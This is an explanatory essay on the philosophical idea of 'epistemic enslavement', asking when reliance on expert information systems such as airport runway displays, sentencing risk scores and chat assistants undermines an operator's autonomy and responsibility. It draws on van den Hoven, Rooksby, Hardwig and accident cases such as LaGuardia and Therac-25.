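# Epistemic Enslavement and Epistemic Empowerment in Human Reliance on Algorithmic Decisions

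## What do epistemic empowerment and epistemic enslavement mean?

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven uses the terms "epistemic empowerment" and "epistemic enslavement" for two things that can happen to people who make decisions with the help of computers. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and reasons for belief.) People are epistemically empowered when computers improve their reasoning and decision-making. A person is epistemically enslaved when she depends on a system for judgments she cannot make herself, and works in what van den Hoven calls an artificial epistemic niche. This is a computerised workplace where she must decide under pressure, with a system that may contain errors and that she cannot inspect. "Enslavement" is a metaphor, and other philosophers dispute whether it fits.

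An operator is anyone who uses a system's output to decide or act, such as a pilot, a doctor, an air traffic controller or a government official. The machine is an expert information system, which *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) defines as one or more computers that store, generate and retrieve information for people to use in making decisions. The more complex ones also give advice on how to act. The term therefore covers both a display that only plots aircraft on a map and a program that recommends a dose of medicine.

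### One controller and one runway

A controller in an airport tower has a screen showing that a runway is clear. The screen is a convenience on a bright day, when she can see the runway herself, but in fog it may be most of the evidence she has.

A controller at Austin, Texas, had no such screen in 2023, when two planes nearly collided in fog. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that he could not see the departing plane from the tower and relied on the sound of its engines to know when it was preparing for takeoff. His judgement was about as unaided as a controller's can be, and this did not improve it. US accident investigators said that a system for tracking aircraft on the ground might have prevented the incident. San Diego had such a system in August of the same year, when a controller and a supervisor let other things distract them from a landing, and a private jet and an airliner came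 within 100 feet of each other. Funk (2025) reports that the system alerted the controller to the conflict, and the jet broke off its landing and circled. The controller still had to make a decision, but the system supplied the information needed to make it.

Rooksby imagines a different case, in which a tower worker has seen a plane heading for the runway while the system shows the runway as clear. The worker believes her eyes. But she has no time to find out which source is right, and she knows that the system is generally far more reliable than she is, so she may treat the runway as clear. If the system is wrong, her sensible policy of deferring to it has led her to discard the better evidence, and the kind of machine that extended the controller's judgement in San Diego has replaced hers.

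A system can also mislead people by giving no warning. On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia airport in New York struck a fire truck that the controller had cleared to cross the runway. The collision killed both pilots and injured 39 other people, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. LaGuardia has a display that should show controllers every plane and vehicle, but the truck had no transponder, the device that reports a vehicle's position (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Newsday, the radar had trouble telling the truck from the vehicles around it, their marks sometimes merged on the display, and no alarm sounded.

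The evidence does not yet establish that this was a case of a person trusting a machine that failed. One controller was handling both ground and local traffic during another emergency, and the head of the investigating agency said more work was needed to establish whether an alert could have prevented the crash. Still, the accident shows that when no alarm sounds, operators of such a system cannot tell from the silence alone whether the runway is safe or the system has lost track of a truck.

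### Cognitive reach and moral grasp

In the conference abstract *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven describes empowerment as the "upgrading" of human reasoning and decision-making by digital devices, limited only by scientific imagination in fields such as artificial intelligence, mathematics and micro-electronics. He worries that computer users may stretch so far that "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". The abstract does not use the word "enslavement", which Rooksby quotes from a paper van den Hoven published in 1998.

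The controller's reach is what she can do with the display, such as keeping apart aircraft she cannot see. Grasp is the ability to think for oneself about the right thing to do, and to account to others for one's actions on the basis of that thinking. Van den Hoven says people have traditionally needed both abilities to count as moral persons. If someone later asks the controller why she let a truck cross, she can truthfully answer, "The screen showed a clear runway," and that may be a good excuse. But it may also be the only answer she has, in which case she is reporting the machine's finding and very little reasoning of her own about the runway. A better display lets her handle more traffic in worse weather but does not obviously improve her grasp, so her reach can grow faster than her grasp even as accidents become rarer.

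Van den Hoven connects this with a change at work, where "artificial authorities" replace the personal ones of traditional organisations. He fears that the ideals of intellectual autonomy and individual responsibility will weaken as this happens. As a remedy, he proposes a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to ensure that conditions allow one to meet one's other duties.

Van den Hoven takes these ideals from Immanuel Kant, who held that everyone ought to think for himself, and John Stuart Mill, who held that "our understanding should be our own". Van den Hoven asks how far anyone can still require this of people in highly computerised workplaces.

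Kant's best-known statement of the demand to think for oneself is his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, which mocks the comfort of having "a book that thinks for me", a pastor to act as one's conscience and a physician to choose one's diet. An expert information system would fit easily on that list. But Kant's demand is less strict than it sounds. He blames people for their immaturity when it comes from a lack of courage, not when it comes from a lack of understanding, and a controller who looks at her screen in fog does not lack courage. Kant also holds that an officer on duty must obey orders, provided that he may criticise them afterwards as a scholar addressing the reading public. On that model, a controller could follow the display during her shift, write up its faults afterwards, and still have thought for herself.

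Kant's officer understands the order and can see that it is a bad one, but a controller who cannot tell when the display is wrong cannot write up its faults. So Kant's concession does not answer van den Hoven's worry.

Mill's phrase comes from *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says people already partly admit the point, and he claims that their desires and impulses should be their own too. Throughout the chapter, he complains that common opinion sees no intrinsic worth in individual spontaneity. If he is right that it has such worth, an operator who gives up her own judgement loses something even when the system is correct, so greater accuracy alone would not settle whether she should defer to it.

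### Why depending on others is ordinary

An obvious reply is that hardly anyone lives up to this ideal, with or without computers. The philosopher John Hardwig made this case before van den Hoven wrote, without mentioning expert systems, in *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985). He begins with the many things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that if a layman B has good reasons to think that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim p, then B also has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are unusual because they are about A. They show that A has done the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence for p.

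B may not have done the inquiry himself, and may be unable to do it, to assess A's results, or even to understand them. Hardwig says he is in this position with relativity. He struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that any amount of effort would enable him to reach the evidence. He still thinks his belief is rational, because otherwise we would have to say that people become less rational as their culture learns more.

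Scientists also depend on others for what they know. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, reporting an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events, from which they isolated 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. No one person could have done the experiment, because it would have taken more than a lifetime and the results would have been obsolete by the end. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does.

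Hardwig calls Kant's maxim a "romantic ideal". He argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, a layman may still refuse to defer if he suspects that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layman has no rational method for choosing between them.

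Van den Hoven accepts nearly all of this. *Knowledge and Democracy in Cyberspace*, an essay he revised from another 1998 paper, restates Hardwig's principle with Einstein as the expert and E=mc² as the claim, and describes inquiry as a "delicate fabric of deferral, epistemic dependence and trust". But he is uneasy about turning a practice that is justified locally into a general policy. He asks who decides who the experts are, whether one can rely on their honesty, and what constant deferring does to a person's self-respect. Dependence alone cannot be what he means by enslavement, since that would make every physicist a slave. His argument relies mainly on the conditions of the workplace. Rooksby doubts that these can support much of it, because such conditions are so common that she would count as enslaved to her mechanic and even to her own glasses.

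Hardwig's formula also needs some adjustment to fit a machine, because a radar display does not have reasons the way Bugg has reasons for his beliefs about charmed particles. In Rooksby's version, the operator has good reason to believe that the system can perform an evaluation which she cannot. That seems right, but her trust then ultimately depends on software, test records and sensors rather than on an expert's reasons, and a failure at any point may be invisible from the tower. At LaGuardia, the failure was a missing transponder, and a controller's general reasons for trusting the system would have been just as good that night as on any other. Hardwig concedes that human experts can also have good reasons to believe something false.

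### From advice to full automation

Operators also differ in how much of the decision they hand over. The classic measure is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the bottom the computer offers no help. Further up it lists options, then narrows them down, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth level it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Above that it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, and at the tenth it ignores the person altogether. For most purposes four arrangements are enough:

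| Arrangement | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| The system informs | Works out what the information means and what to do about it |
| The system recommends | Accepts, changes or rejects a proposed action |
| The system acts unless vetoed | Has to notice a mistake and stop the action in time |
| The system acts alone | Watches, or learns of the result later |

One workplace can contain several of these at once. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scale by separating four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. LaGuardia's tower display automates the first two and leaves clearances to the controller. The red lights at the runway's entrances, which signal crossing traffic to stop, switch on and off automatically. On the night of the collision they stayed lit until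 the fire truck reached the edge of the runway, about three seconds before the impact. The truck's crew therefore had a controller's permission to cross while the automatic lights were signalling them to stop.

Researchers have recently drawn up similar scales for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, names five levels after the user's role: operator (here, someone who directs every action), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission, and Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. An observer can read the agent's activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting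 organisations' own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

Scales of this kind measure who acts and are a poor guide to who understands. A display that only provides information ranks low on any of them, but in fog it can determine the controller's decision almost completely because she has nothing to check it against.

### Knowledge, control and freedom

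Philosophers commonly place three conditions on moral responsibility, which help describe what an operator can keep or lose. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome (control), been able to know and consider what her action might lead to (knowledge), and been free to act otherwise (freedom). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) applies these conditions to computers. Computers can increase or reduce a person's control, knowledge and freedom. A remote-controlled robot, for instance, lets a rescue worker find out what is around the next corner, but working remotely can also hide from operators how their actions affect people far away.

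In practice, a person can have some of knowledge, control and freedom without having all three. Judges in several US states have consulted risk scores when sentencing, and a 2016 investigation showed that they did not fully understand how the program calculated the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The judges could still pass a different sentence, so they had control and freedom but lacked knowledge. Someone observing an AI agent may have knowledge but little control, able to follow in the logs exactly how a task is going wrong but unable to correct it except by shutting everything down. An official whose employer requires her to sign whatever the system produces has control in the limited causal sense that nothing happens without her signature, but she is not free to withhold it. A person who can veto an action but has only two seconds to do so is free to stop it, but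 has little control over whether it stops.

In people's experience, though, the three seem to be linked. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a task that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about feelings, and someone who feels ignorant may know as much as someone who doesn't. But they suggest that an operator who loses her freedom to choose may stop thinking of herself as someone who knows what is going on, even if she still has all the information.

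## When does relying on a system become enslavement?

Van den Hoven defined epistemic enslavement in a 1998 chapter on moral responsibility, public office and information technology. A user U is epistemically enslaved to an expert information system S if U is epistemically dependent on S and "narrowly embedded" in an epistemic niche of which S is part. Rooksby, who quotes the definition, takes the second condition to mean only that the person inhabits the niche. Most operators do so for only part of their working day. A controller leaves the niche when she goes on her break, so on this definition she can be enslaved while she handles traffic but not during the break.

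Following Hardwig, Rooksby explains dependence as a situation in which the operator has good reason to believe the system but cannot assess its claim herself. Van den Hoven's own wording, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp quote it in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2022), instead stresses how the user explains her actions. She is dependent if she "cannot but cast her account" of what she did, and why, wholly in terms of the system. She may have no "system independent reasons" to give.

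These two accounts can give different results for the same person. A clerk who distrusts a program but has no other basis for her decisions lacks good reason to believe it, so she is not dependent in Hardwig's sense. Yet she could explain her decisions only by pointing to the program. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would count her as dependent, because they define dependence as difficulty in independently verifying a system's outputs, whether or not the user trusts the system. Dependence in this sense is a matter of degree, and a controller's dependence can change with the weather.

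### The four conditions in an airport tower

Van den Hoven gives four conditions which, if they all hold, are enough to make a workplace an epistemic niche. Rooksby summarises them as follows:

| Condition | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Inscrutability (his word is "inscrutinizability") | Nobody can monitor what all the computers are doing (inaccessibility), or nobody can keep track of it all (intractability) |
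| Pressure | There is very little time, the operator must decide, and she cannot get extra expertise from outside the niche |
| Error | The system may have a flawed specification or model of the world, brittleness (a tendency to fail outside familiar situations), bugs, faults that testing and proof cannot exclude, or unpredictable behaviour that emerges when people connect systems together |
| Opacity | Given the other three, the system is unsuited to the questioning by which people usually identify experts and find out how reliable they are |

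The LaGuardia tower on the night of the collision is a good test case for these conditions. Its display system combines surface radar, aircraft transponder signals, position broadcasts and data from other computers into one picture of the airfield. A controller on shift has no practical way to retrace how the software arrived at each mark, so the tower meets the inscrutability condition, at least in the form of intractability.

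It also meets the error condition. Seven emergency vehicles were waiting to cross, but the display showed only two marks, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The vehicles had no transponders to tell them apart, so the software could not match the truck's path with the jet's and predicted no conflict. The NTSB mentions no bug, and technicians had done the weekly maintenance the day before, so the error seems best described as brittleness.

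The same kind of system failed differently at New York's JFK airport, where one controller cleared a Swiss Air flight for takeoff and another cleared four jetliners to cross the same runway. According to the NTSB's *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California*, no alert sounded because the Swiss plane never reached the acceleration and speed that the software required to classify a plane as departing. The specification was flawed because its definition of a departing aircraft did not cover this one.

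The pressure condition is harder to judge. At LaGuardia, about 20 seconds passed between the controller's permission to cross and the collision, and he told the truck to stop after eight seconds. His only colleague in the tower was busy coordinating the emergency that the trucks were trying to reach. He had little time and little help, but it is less clear that he had to decide at once, since a controller who is unsure can usually keep a vehicle waiting while he checks. Waiting would have delayed the trucks, but that would have been less serious than a collision.

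Because of opacity, a controller cannot ask a mark on a screen "Are you sure?" and listen for hesitation in the answer, as she could with a colleague. Rooksby does not discuss this condition separately because she thinks it adds little to the first three.

An operator can work in a niche and still make a mistake that has little to do with the machine. Even if the tower was a niche, it does not follow that the controller was enslaved, because he may not have been dependent. He had cleared the jet to land two minutes before he let the truck cross, and the airport's weather station had last reported visibility of about seven miles in light rain. He therefore had reasons of his own to think that a plane was coming, and the NTSB does not say that he relied on the display or on the absence of an alarm.

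### Is everyone enslaved to a mechanic?

Rooksby's first objection is that the definition is far too broad. She argues that three of the four conditions come with almost any dependence on an expert. A car owner lacks the skill to cross-examine her mechanic and has no way of knowing if he has made a mistake. Only the fourth condition, pressure, adds anything to dependence. Enslavement therefore "boils down to" dependence plus a need to decide quickly, and people are often in that position, at work and elsewhere. By this definition, Rooksby is enslaved to her mechanic, her glasses and the makers of her power tools. She allows that the word could be used consistently in this way, but she thinks it overstates the modest point that relying on other people's expert work is broadly justified and will still let us down in the few cases where the expert is wrong.

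The glasses are the weakest of these examples. *Computer says no*, a 2025 doctoral thesis by Weggemans on the authority of digital technology, points out that people look through glasses and do not treat them as a source of messages to believe or obey. A controller whose screen shows a clear runway has been given a claim that she can accept or reject, whereas someone wearing the wrong prescription just sees badly.

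The mechanic is a better comparison, and here Rooksby may dismiss the opacity condition too quickly. A customer who knows nothing about engines can still ask why a repair is needed, notice a vague answer, consider what the mechanic stands to earn and call another garage. Hardwig allows laymen to doubt an expert on such grounds, but van den Hoven says the niche makes these checks difficult. Koskinen (2023) writes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers of science widely accept that collaboration needs trust and not just reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. On that view, a customer can trust a mechanic but can only rely on a display, which cannot be held accountable.

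Rooksby replies to part of this that it may or may not be right to hold a maker responsible when ordinary equipment fails, and she sees no reason to treat expert systems differently. That seems correct about blame after an accident, but it does not restore the customer's ability to question her source beforehand. That ability matters only when there is time to ask, since the mechanic's willingness to answer questions is no use to a customer whose brakes have already failed on a hill.

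If pressure is what turns dependence into enslavement, the definition also leaves out some people one would expect it to include. In 2015, the governor of Washington State announced that prisons had been releasing inmates early for 13 years because software had miscalculated their sentences. More than 3,200 people had left prison too soon. The staff had time to check the results, since a sentence takes months or years to run. They could also have calculated the sentences by hand, as the governor ordered them to do until programmers had repaired the software. The family of an assault victim noticed that a release date was wrong. When a state Senate committee asked why nobody had checked, the head of the corrections department said he did not believe there was a system in place that would catch a mistake in a computer algorithm. These officials followed the software as completely as any controller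 in fog, but they were not in a niche if that requires time pressure.

Weggemans describes how parking officers have gradually moved towards a similar position. Officers used to read the meter or the printed ticket behind the windscreen. Then drivers began to register their number plates electronically, and officers had to look them up on a handheld computer. Some cities now use cars with roof cameras that read more than 1,000 plates an hour, and an officer at a desk looks at the scans and issues the fine or sends a colleague to the spot. No emergency forces the officer at the desk to hurry, but that officer has no printed ticket to check and has not seen the street.

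These cases suggest that the most important part of the pressure condition is the last, the lack of any help from outside the niche. A shortage of time can prevent people from getting that help, but so can a heavy workload, a redesign that removes the paper evidence, or a department that never plans for anyone to check. Rooksby's formula would then need a small change, so that enslavement means dependence without a practicable way of checking, whatever prevents the checking. Enslavement would still be common under this definition, which leaves out most visits to a mechanic but includes offices where nobody is in a hurry.

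### Does the niche compel belief?

Van den Hoven argues that operators in a niche cannot help believing what the system reports, which is a stronger claim than saying they have trouble checking it. Rooksby reconstructs the argument from two premises.

The first premise is that people do not choose their beliefs at will. Philosophers call the opposite view doxastic voluntarism, and few hold it. A controller can decide to pick up a telephone, but she cannot simply decide to believe that it is raining. The second premise is that the controller's training has taught her to treat the system's model of her field as accurate. So when the system indicates that the runway is clear, she has no choice but to believe it. Van den Hoven infers that she lacks intellectual autonomy, since she does not know the grounds for what she accepts. He also infers that she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully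 justify her actions to others, which he thinks affects her responsibility for any harm.

Rooksby accepts that belief is not voluntary but denies that the conclusion follows. The fuel gauge in her car is usually right and she usually believes it, but nothing compels her to. A further objection is that if people do not choose their beliefs, then evidence, habit and training produce them, and the system's report is only one piece of evidence. A controller who sees a plane rolling towards the runway does not choose to believe that either. The first premise therefore gives no reason to expect the controller to believe the screen instead. Which one an operator believes depends on how strong the training is and how much other evidence the operator has.

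Stanislav Petrov's case shows that training and a near-perfect niche may not be enough. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported the launch of five American missiles. The screen showed the reliability of the information as high. Military protocol required him to report an attack, and the missiles would have arrived in little more than 20 minutes. He could not inspect the satellite, and ground radar could not yet have detected a real launch. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that he doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he already distrusted the system. Weggemans adds that Petrov later called his decision a 50-50 guess.

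Van den Hoven's claim, as Rooksby presents it, is that an operator in a niche literally has no choice. A single clear exception is enough to refute that, though one man's decision is little evidence of what most operators would do. Petrov could doubt the satellite without checking a second one because he had some general knowledge of how wars start. No designer had put that knowledge into the system, and working in the niche did not prevent him from using it.

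Judges in Kentucky resisted a computer in larger numbers. A law passed in 2011 required them to consult an algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would flee or reoffend before trial. Following it would have meant releasing 90% of defendants without a financial condition. According to research by Megan Stevenson that Weggemans discusses, judges did this in less than a third of cases. They are a weaker counterexample than Petrov, because they had a defendant's file to read and long experience of deciding without the tool. They do show that an official duty to consult a system need not produce belief in it. (Their departures from it were not obviously wise: they overrode its recommendation more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.)

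### Acting on a report one does not believe

Rooksby explains how an operator can follow a system without believing it, using a distinction from L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe that p is to have a strong sense that p is true, whether or not one acts on it. To accept that p is to decide to use p as a premise in working out what to think and do, whether or not one feels that it is true. A barrister, for example, may accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial. Because acceptance is a decision, people can accept something at will even though nobody can believe at will.

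This explains Rooksby's tower worker, who saw a plane heading for a runway that the system reported as clear. She believes that the runway is not clear, but she accepts that it is. Rooksby says that if there is an accident, the worker's defence should be that deferring was rational in the circumstances. She cannot claim that she had no choice about what to think.

Something similar appears to have happened in the 2007 Wimbledon men's final. Roger Federer thought a shot by Rafael Nadal had landed out, but the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system showed it touching the line. Federer asked the umpire, Carlos Ramos, to have the system turned off. Ramos refused and let the decision stand, though he seemed to suggest that he too had thought the ball was out. The Telegraph's account, which Weggemans quotes, does not make clear whether he still thought so after seeing the replay. If he did, he accepted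 Hawk-Eye's decision without believing it.

The tower worker is a problematic counterexample, however, because she has seen the plane. This gives her the kind of "system independent reason" that van den Hoven says a dependent user may lack, so she hardly depends on the system for that runway at that moment. Van den Hoven could reply that he never had people like her in mind. If she could not see the runway, it would be much less clear what she could base a contrary belief on. She could still withhold belief, as Petrov more or less did, but a controller who doubted every mark on her screen could not do her job.

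So Rooksby's objection refutes the claim that a niche always compels belief, but not the narrower claim that an operator with good reason to trust the system and no other evidence will nearly always believe it. It would be odd to criticise her for doing so. If she does have other evidence, she may disbelieve the system and still act on its report.

The second situation looks worse for the tower worker in one respect. An operator who believes a false report at least acts on her own view of the facts, while the tower worker has the right view but it makes no difference to what she does. Rooksby concludes that the tower worker keeps some intellectual autonomy because she is free to disbelieve the system. This is true, but van den Hoven also cared whether people could act on their thinking and answer for it, and the tower worker can't act on hers.

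Her disbelief is still useful, because she may hesitate or look again, and after her shift she can report that the display showed a clear runway when she could see a plane. A colleague who believed the display would have nothing to report. Someone watching them work would not see this difference, though, since both controllers give the same clearance. Authority, as Weggemans describes it, covers both controllers, because it includes people who accept what an authority communicates out of trust and respect, and people who are willing to act as if they did.

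Van den Hoven has since restated his worry without assuming that belief is compelled. In *AI and Ethics* (2023), a talk at the European Parliament, he warned of settings in which nobody can overrule an AI system without taking "a moral risk that one cannot justify at that very moment". The person is then "effectively reduced to a component of the system". The tower worker fits this description well. She may be certain of what she saw, but if she stops the traffic and is wrong, her only defence is that she trusted a glance out of the window over a system with a much better record. Whether she ought to comply is a separate question. But because the restated worry is about her reasons rather than her beliefs, Rooksby's second objection does not apply to it.

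### Learned models and chat assistants

The expert systems of the 1990s typically worked by rules that people wrote. An engineer could read any one of the rules, even if nobody could keep track of thousands of them working together. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, and an engineer cannot tell from the numbers inside it why it gave a particular answer. Koskinen calls many AI applications in science epistemically opaque "in an essential manner". Such systems meet the inscrutability condition more fully than the ones van den Hoven wrote about.

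The error condition also holds, with some changes. There may be no written model of the field to check for flaws, and mistakes can come from the training data instead of a programmer's slip. In his 2023 talk, van den Hoven harshly criticized generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. He said that such systems only mimic the use of language to describe things, and that for them representing the world is "a happy coincidence". His remark concerns what developers train the systems to do and does not settle how often their answers are true. His argument about enslavement also does not require the systems to be unreliable, because users of a system that is nearly always right have better reason to depend on it and less practice at noticing its mistakes.

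HireVue's software, which scores job applicants on recorded interviews, comes close to meeting all four conditions. Recruiters could watch the recordings and judge for themselves, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that recruiters have too little time per candidate for this to be realistic, so they rely on a score whose mistakes are hard to spot. An air traffic controller learns quickly when two planes have come too close, but recruiters seldom discover mistakes later because they never see how a good candidate whom the system rejected would have done in the job.

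Someone using a chat assistant at home, by contrast, is usually not under pressure in any of van den Hoven's three senses, because she has time, need not decide anything today and can look the matter up elsewhere. But his concern extended beyond emergencies. In a 1999 article on electronic publishing and research, he suggested that the Web might weaken a scientist's capacity to take full responsibility, because it made the reliability of information uncertain. If the person at home stops looking things up, she may become just as dependent as the recruiter. Without a niche, though, she is not enslaved under the 1998 definition.

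Chat assistants differ most from older systems on the opacity condition. A user can ask one why it gave an answer, object to the reason and get a reply, which closely resembles the questioning that van den Hoven thought computers did not allow. Some early expert systems could list the rules behind a recommendation, but they could not discuss a user's doubts in ordinary language. This is an improvement when the reply contains something the user can check, such as a calculation or the name of a document, but otherwise she only has more output from the system she was trying to assess.

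Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use an example to show why a good explanation may not be enough. Imagine a program that decides between A and not-A by flipping a coin. A user can fully understand how it works and still not know whether its answer is correct, because checking the answer requires information from outside the program. They count separate tools for explaining an algorithm as a form of independent verification, since such tools are not part of the original system. An assistant's account of its own answer is not independent in this way.

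Whether a chat assistant belongs to a niche therefore depends a good deal on the job. A student with a free evening can check the book that the assistant cites, but a nurse who must answer a patient in two minutes, with no colleague to ask, may be as confined as a controller in fog. Rooksby advises employees to use quieter parts of the working day to look for and report unnecessary pressures that their institution creates. The recruiter's lack of time is a clear example, because her employer could take her out of the niche by giving her time to watch the interviews, without changing the software.

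## Is an operator who could not check the system responsible for the harm?

Van den Hoven introduced the concept of epistemic enslavement to explain an operator's responsibility for harm. Suppose a recruiter rejects a good candidate because the software's score was wrong, or a controller sends a truck across an occupied runway because her screen showed it empty. The harm would not have happened without the operator, but most people would hesitate to blame her as they would someone who knew the facts and ignored them. Van den Hoven goes further and concludes that an enslaved operator loses her status as an autonomous moral person and so is not responsible for the disaster.

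Rooksby reconstructs his argument. With one unstated premise added as step 4, it runs as follows:

1. An enslaved operator accepts what the system reports without knowing the grounds on which it is true, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
2. Because she lacks intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her action to others.
3. Deciding for oneself and accounting to others are part of what makes someone morally autonomous.
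4. Only a morally autonomous person can be morally responsible for harm.
5. An enslaved operator is therefore not morally responsible for a disaster that results from her use of the system.

Step 2 is the doubtful one. Hardwig cannot assess the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but he can decide for himself whether to smoke and can explain his decision. Rooksby points out that if ignorance of the grounds for a belief removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we ordinarily assume. Van den Hoven can reply that Hardwig has time to ask around and the controller does not, but a controller who has no time to check a fact may still be able to decide what to do about it.

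### The French police officers

Rooksby makes this point with a case from van den Hoven's own chapter. French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car because a computer had wrongly listed it as stolen. Rooksby grants that the officers were enslaved with regard to the listing. But the computer only listed the car as stolen and did not recommend what to do.

Rooksby applies a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo. Ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not have avoided the act while ignorant and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. She assumes the officers had less deadly options, such as (one might add) following the car. They could therefore have avoided the killing even while believing the car was stolen. She concludes they are answerable for the shooting, though perhaps not for their false belief, and leaves open whether they also deserve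 blame.

The example suits her argument unusually well, because a car theft would not normally justify killing the driver, so the officers' act was wrong even on the information they had. A controller who sends a truck across a runway that her screen shows as clear is in a different position, because her act would have been sensible if the screen had been right. She also has discretion, since she could have held the truck. But almost anyone who acts on a false report has discretion in that sense, including a nurse who gives the correct dose from a mislabelled bottle. Discretion seems to support blame mainly when the act was already doubtful on the information available.

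Rooksby accepts that her reply fails for operators with little or no discretion, such as those who take orders from an expert information system and have no reasonable alternative to obeying. This exception may cover more people than she suggests. The tower worker in her own example is formally free to stop the traffic, but Rooksby says the system's better record may leave the worker without a reasonable alternative. If so, the exception covers the worker too.

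The second half of Milo's test, whether the operator should have known better, can be just as hard to apply. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of its operators testified that she had become used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose, because the warning looked like all the others.

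Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, takes a stricter view of people who decide with AI. She argues that they remain free and can get relevant information, so they may be blameworthy for letting their own knowledge erode unless someone deceives or forces them. That seems fair to someone at home who has stopped looking things up. It seems harsh on the Therac-25 operator, who could have stopped treatment at every message but had no way to make the messages clearer.

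### Duties that begin before the decision

Van den Hoven does not want to leave operators without responsibility, so he looks at what they could have done earlier. He builds on the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who understands a responsibility as a duty to see to it that something comes about, rather than just to perform a prescribed action. In Goodin's account, the person must satisfy herself that some process will produce the result, check from time to time that it is still working, and change it if it no longer seems likely to succeed.

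Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, repeat an example from the 1998 chapter about someone who has to make the correct payments on Friday. If that person is an official who pays out benefits with the help of a computer program, her three responsibilities might look like this:

| Responsibility | General duty | The official's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Task responsibility | See to it that X comes about | The right people receive the right amounts on Friday |
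| Negative task responsibility | See to it that bringing about X does no harm | No family loses its rent money because the program wrongly stopped a payment |
| Meta-task responsibility | See to it that conditions make it possible to bring about X, and to do so without harm | By Thursday she can read the program's payment list, has time to check doubtful entries and knows whom to call about them |

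On Friday afternoon, the program marks a family as ineligible. The official has hundreds of payments to release before the banks close, the office that holds the family's file is closed, and she has no basis for disagreeing with the program. By van den Hoven's definition, she is now enslaved, though she was not on Tuesday. If the family asks why no money came, she can say that she had no way of checking. They can then ask what she did earlier in the week to make sure she could check. Similarly, a drunk driver's inability to steer does not excuse him if he chose to drink before driving.

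In this way, meta-task responsibility makes enslavement a partial excuse at best. Van den Hoven also indicates that before an operator acts on the output of a system she will depend on, she should inquire into whether it is acceptable, with effort proportionate to the harm she could expect if the output were wrong. An official who sends out small refunds therefore needs to inquire less than a controller whose mistakes could kill people.

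"At best" seems too strong, however, because the excuse is partial only for people who neglected an inquiry they could have made. For people who made it, the excuse is close to complete. Suppose the official tested the program on old cases, found that it mishandled one type of family, reported this in writing and got no answer. Her manager then orders her to release the payments as listed. She seems blameless, except perhaps for not refusing the order. She still owes the family an explanation, but she has a good one, unlike a colleague who never looked into the program.

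Others share her duty. In van den Hoven's example, "relevant others" must see to it before Friday that the person can do the job, and must not prevent it. Designers must not make it impossible for users to meet their obligations.

### How much can one employee check?

Rooksby thinks van den Hoven still asks too much of the individual operator. She begins with a man who has to feed his dog and plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday. Some of his meta-task responsibilities, which she calls internal, concern himself, such as keeping his Saturdays free and knowing which bus to catch. If his plan requires chopped chicken livers, he may also have to make sure that the shop has them, which is an external responsibility. Rooksby finds external responsibilities rather far-fetched even here, unless they require only reasonable steps. For an employee in a large organisation, they would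 include making sure that the computers work properly and that everyone the employee relies on, junior or senior, is doing their part without causing harm.

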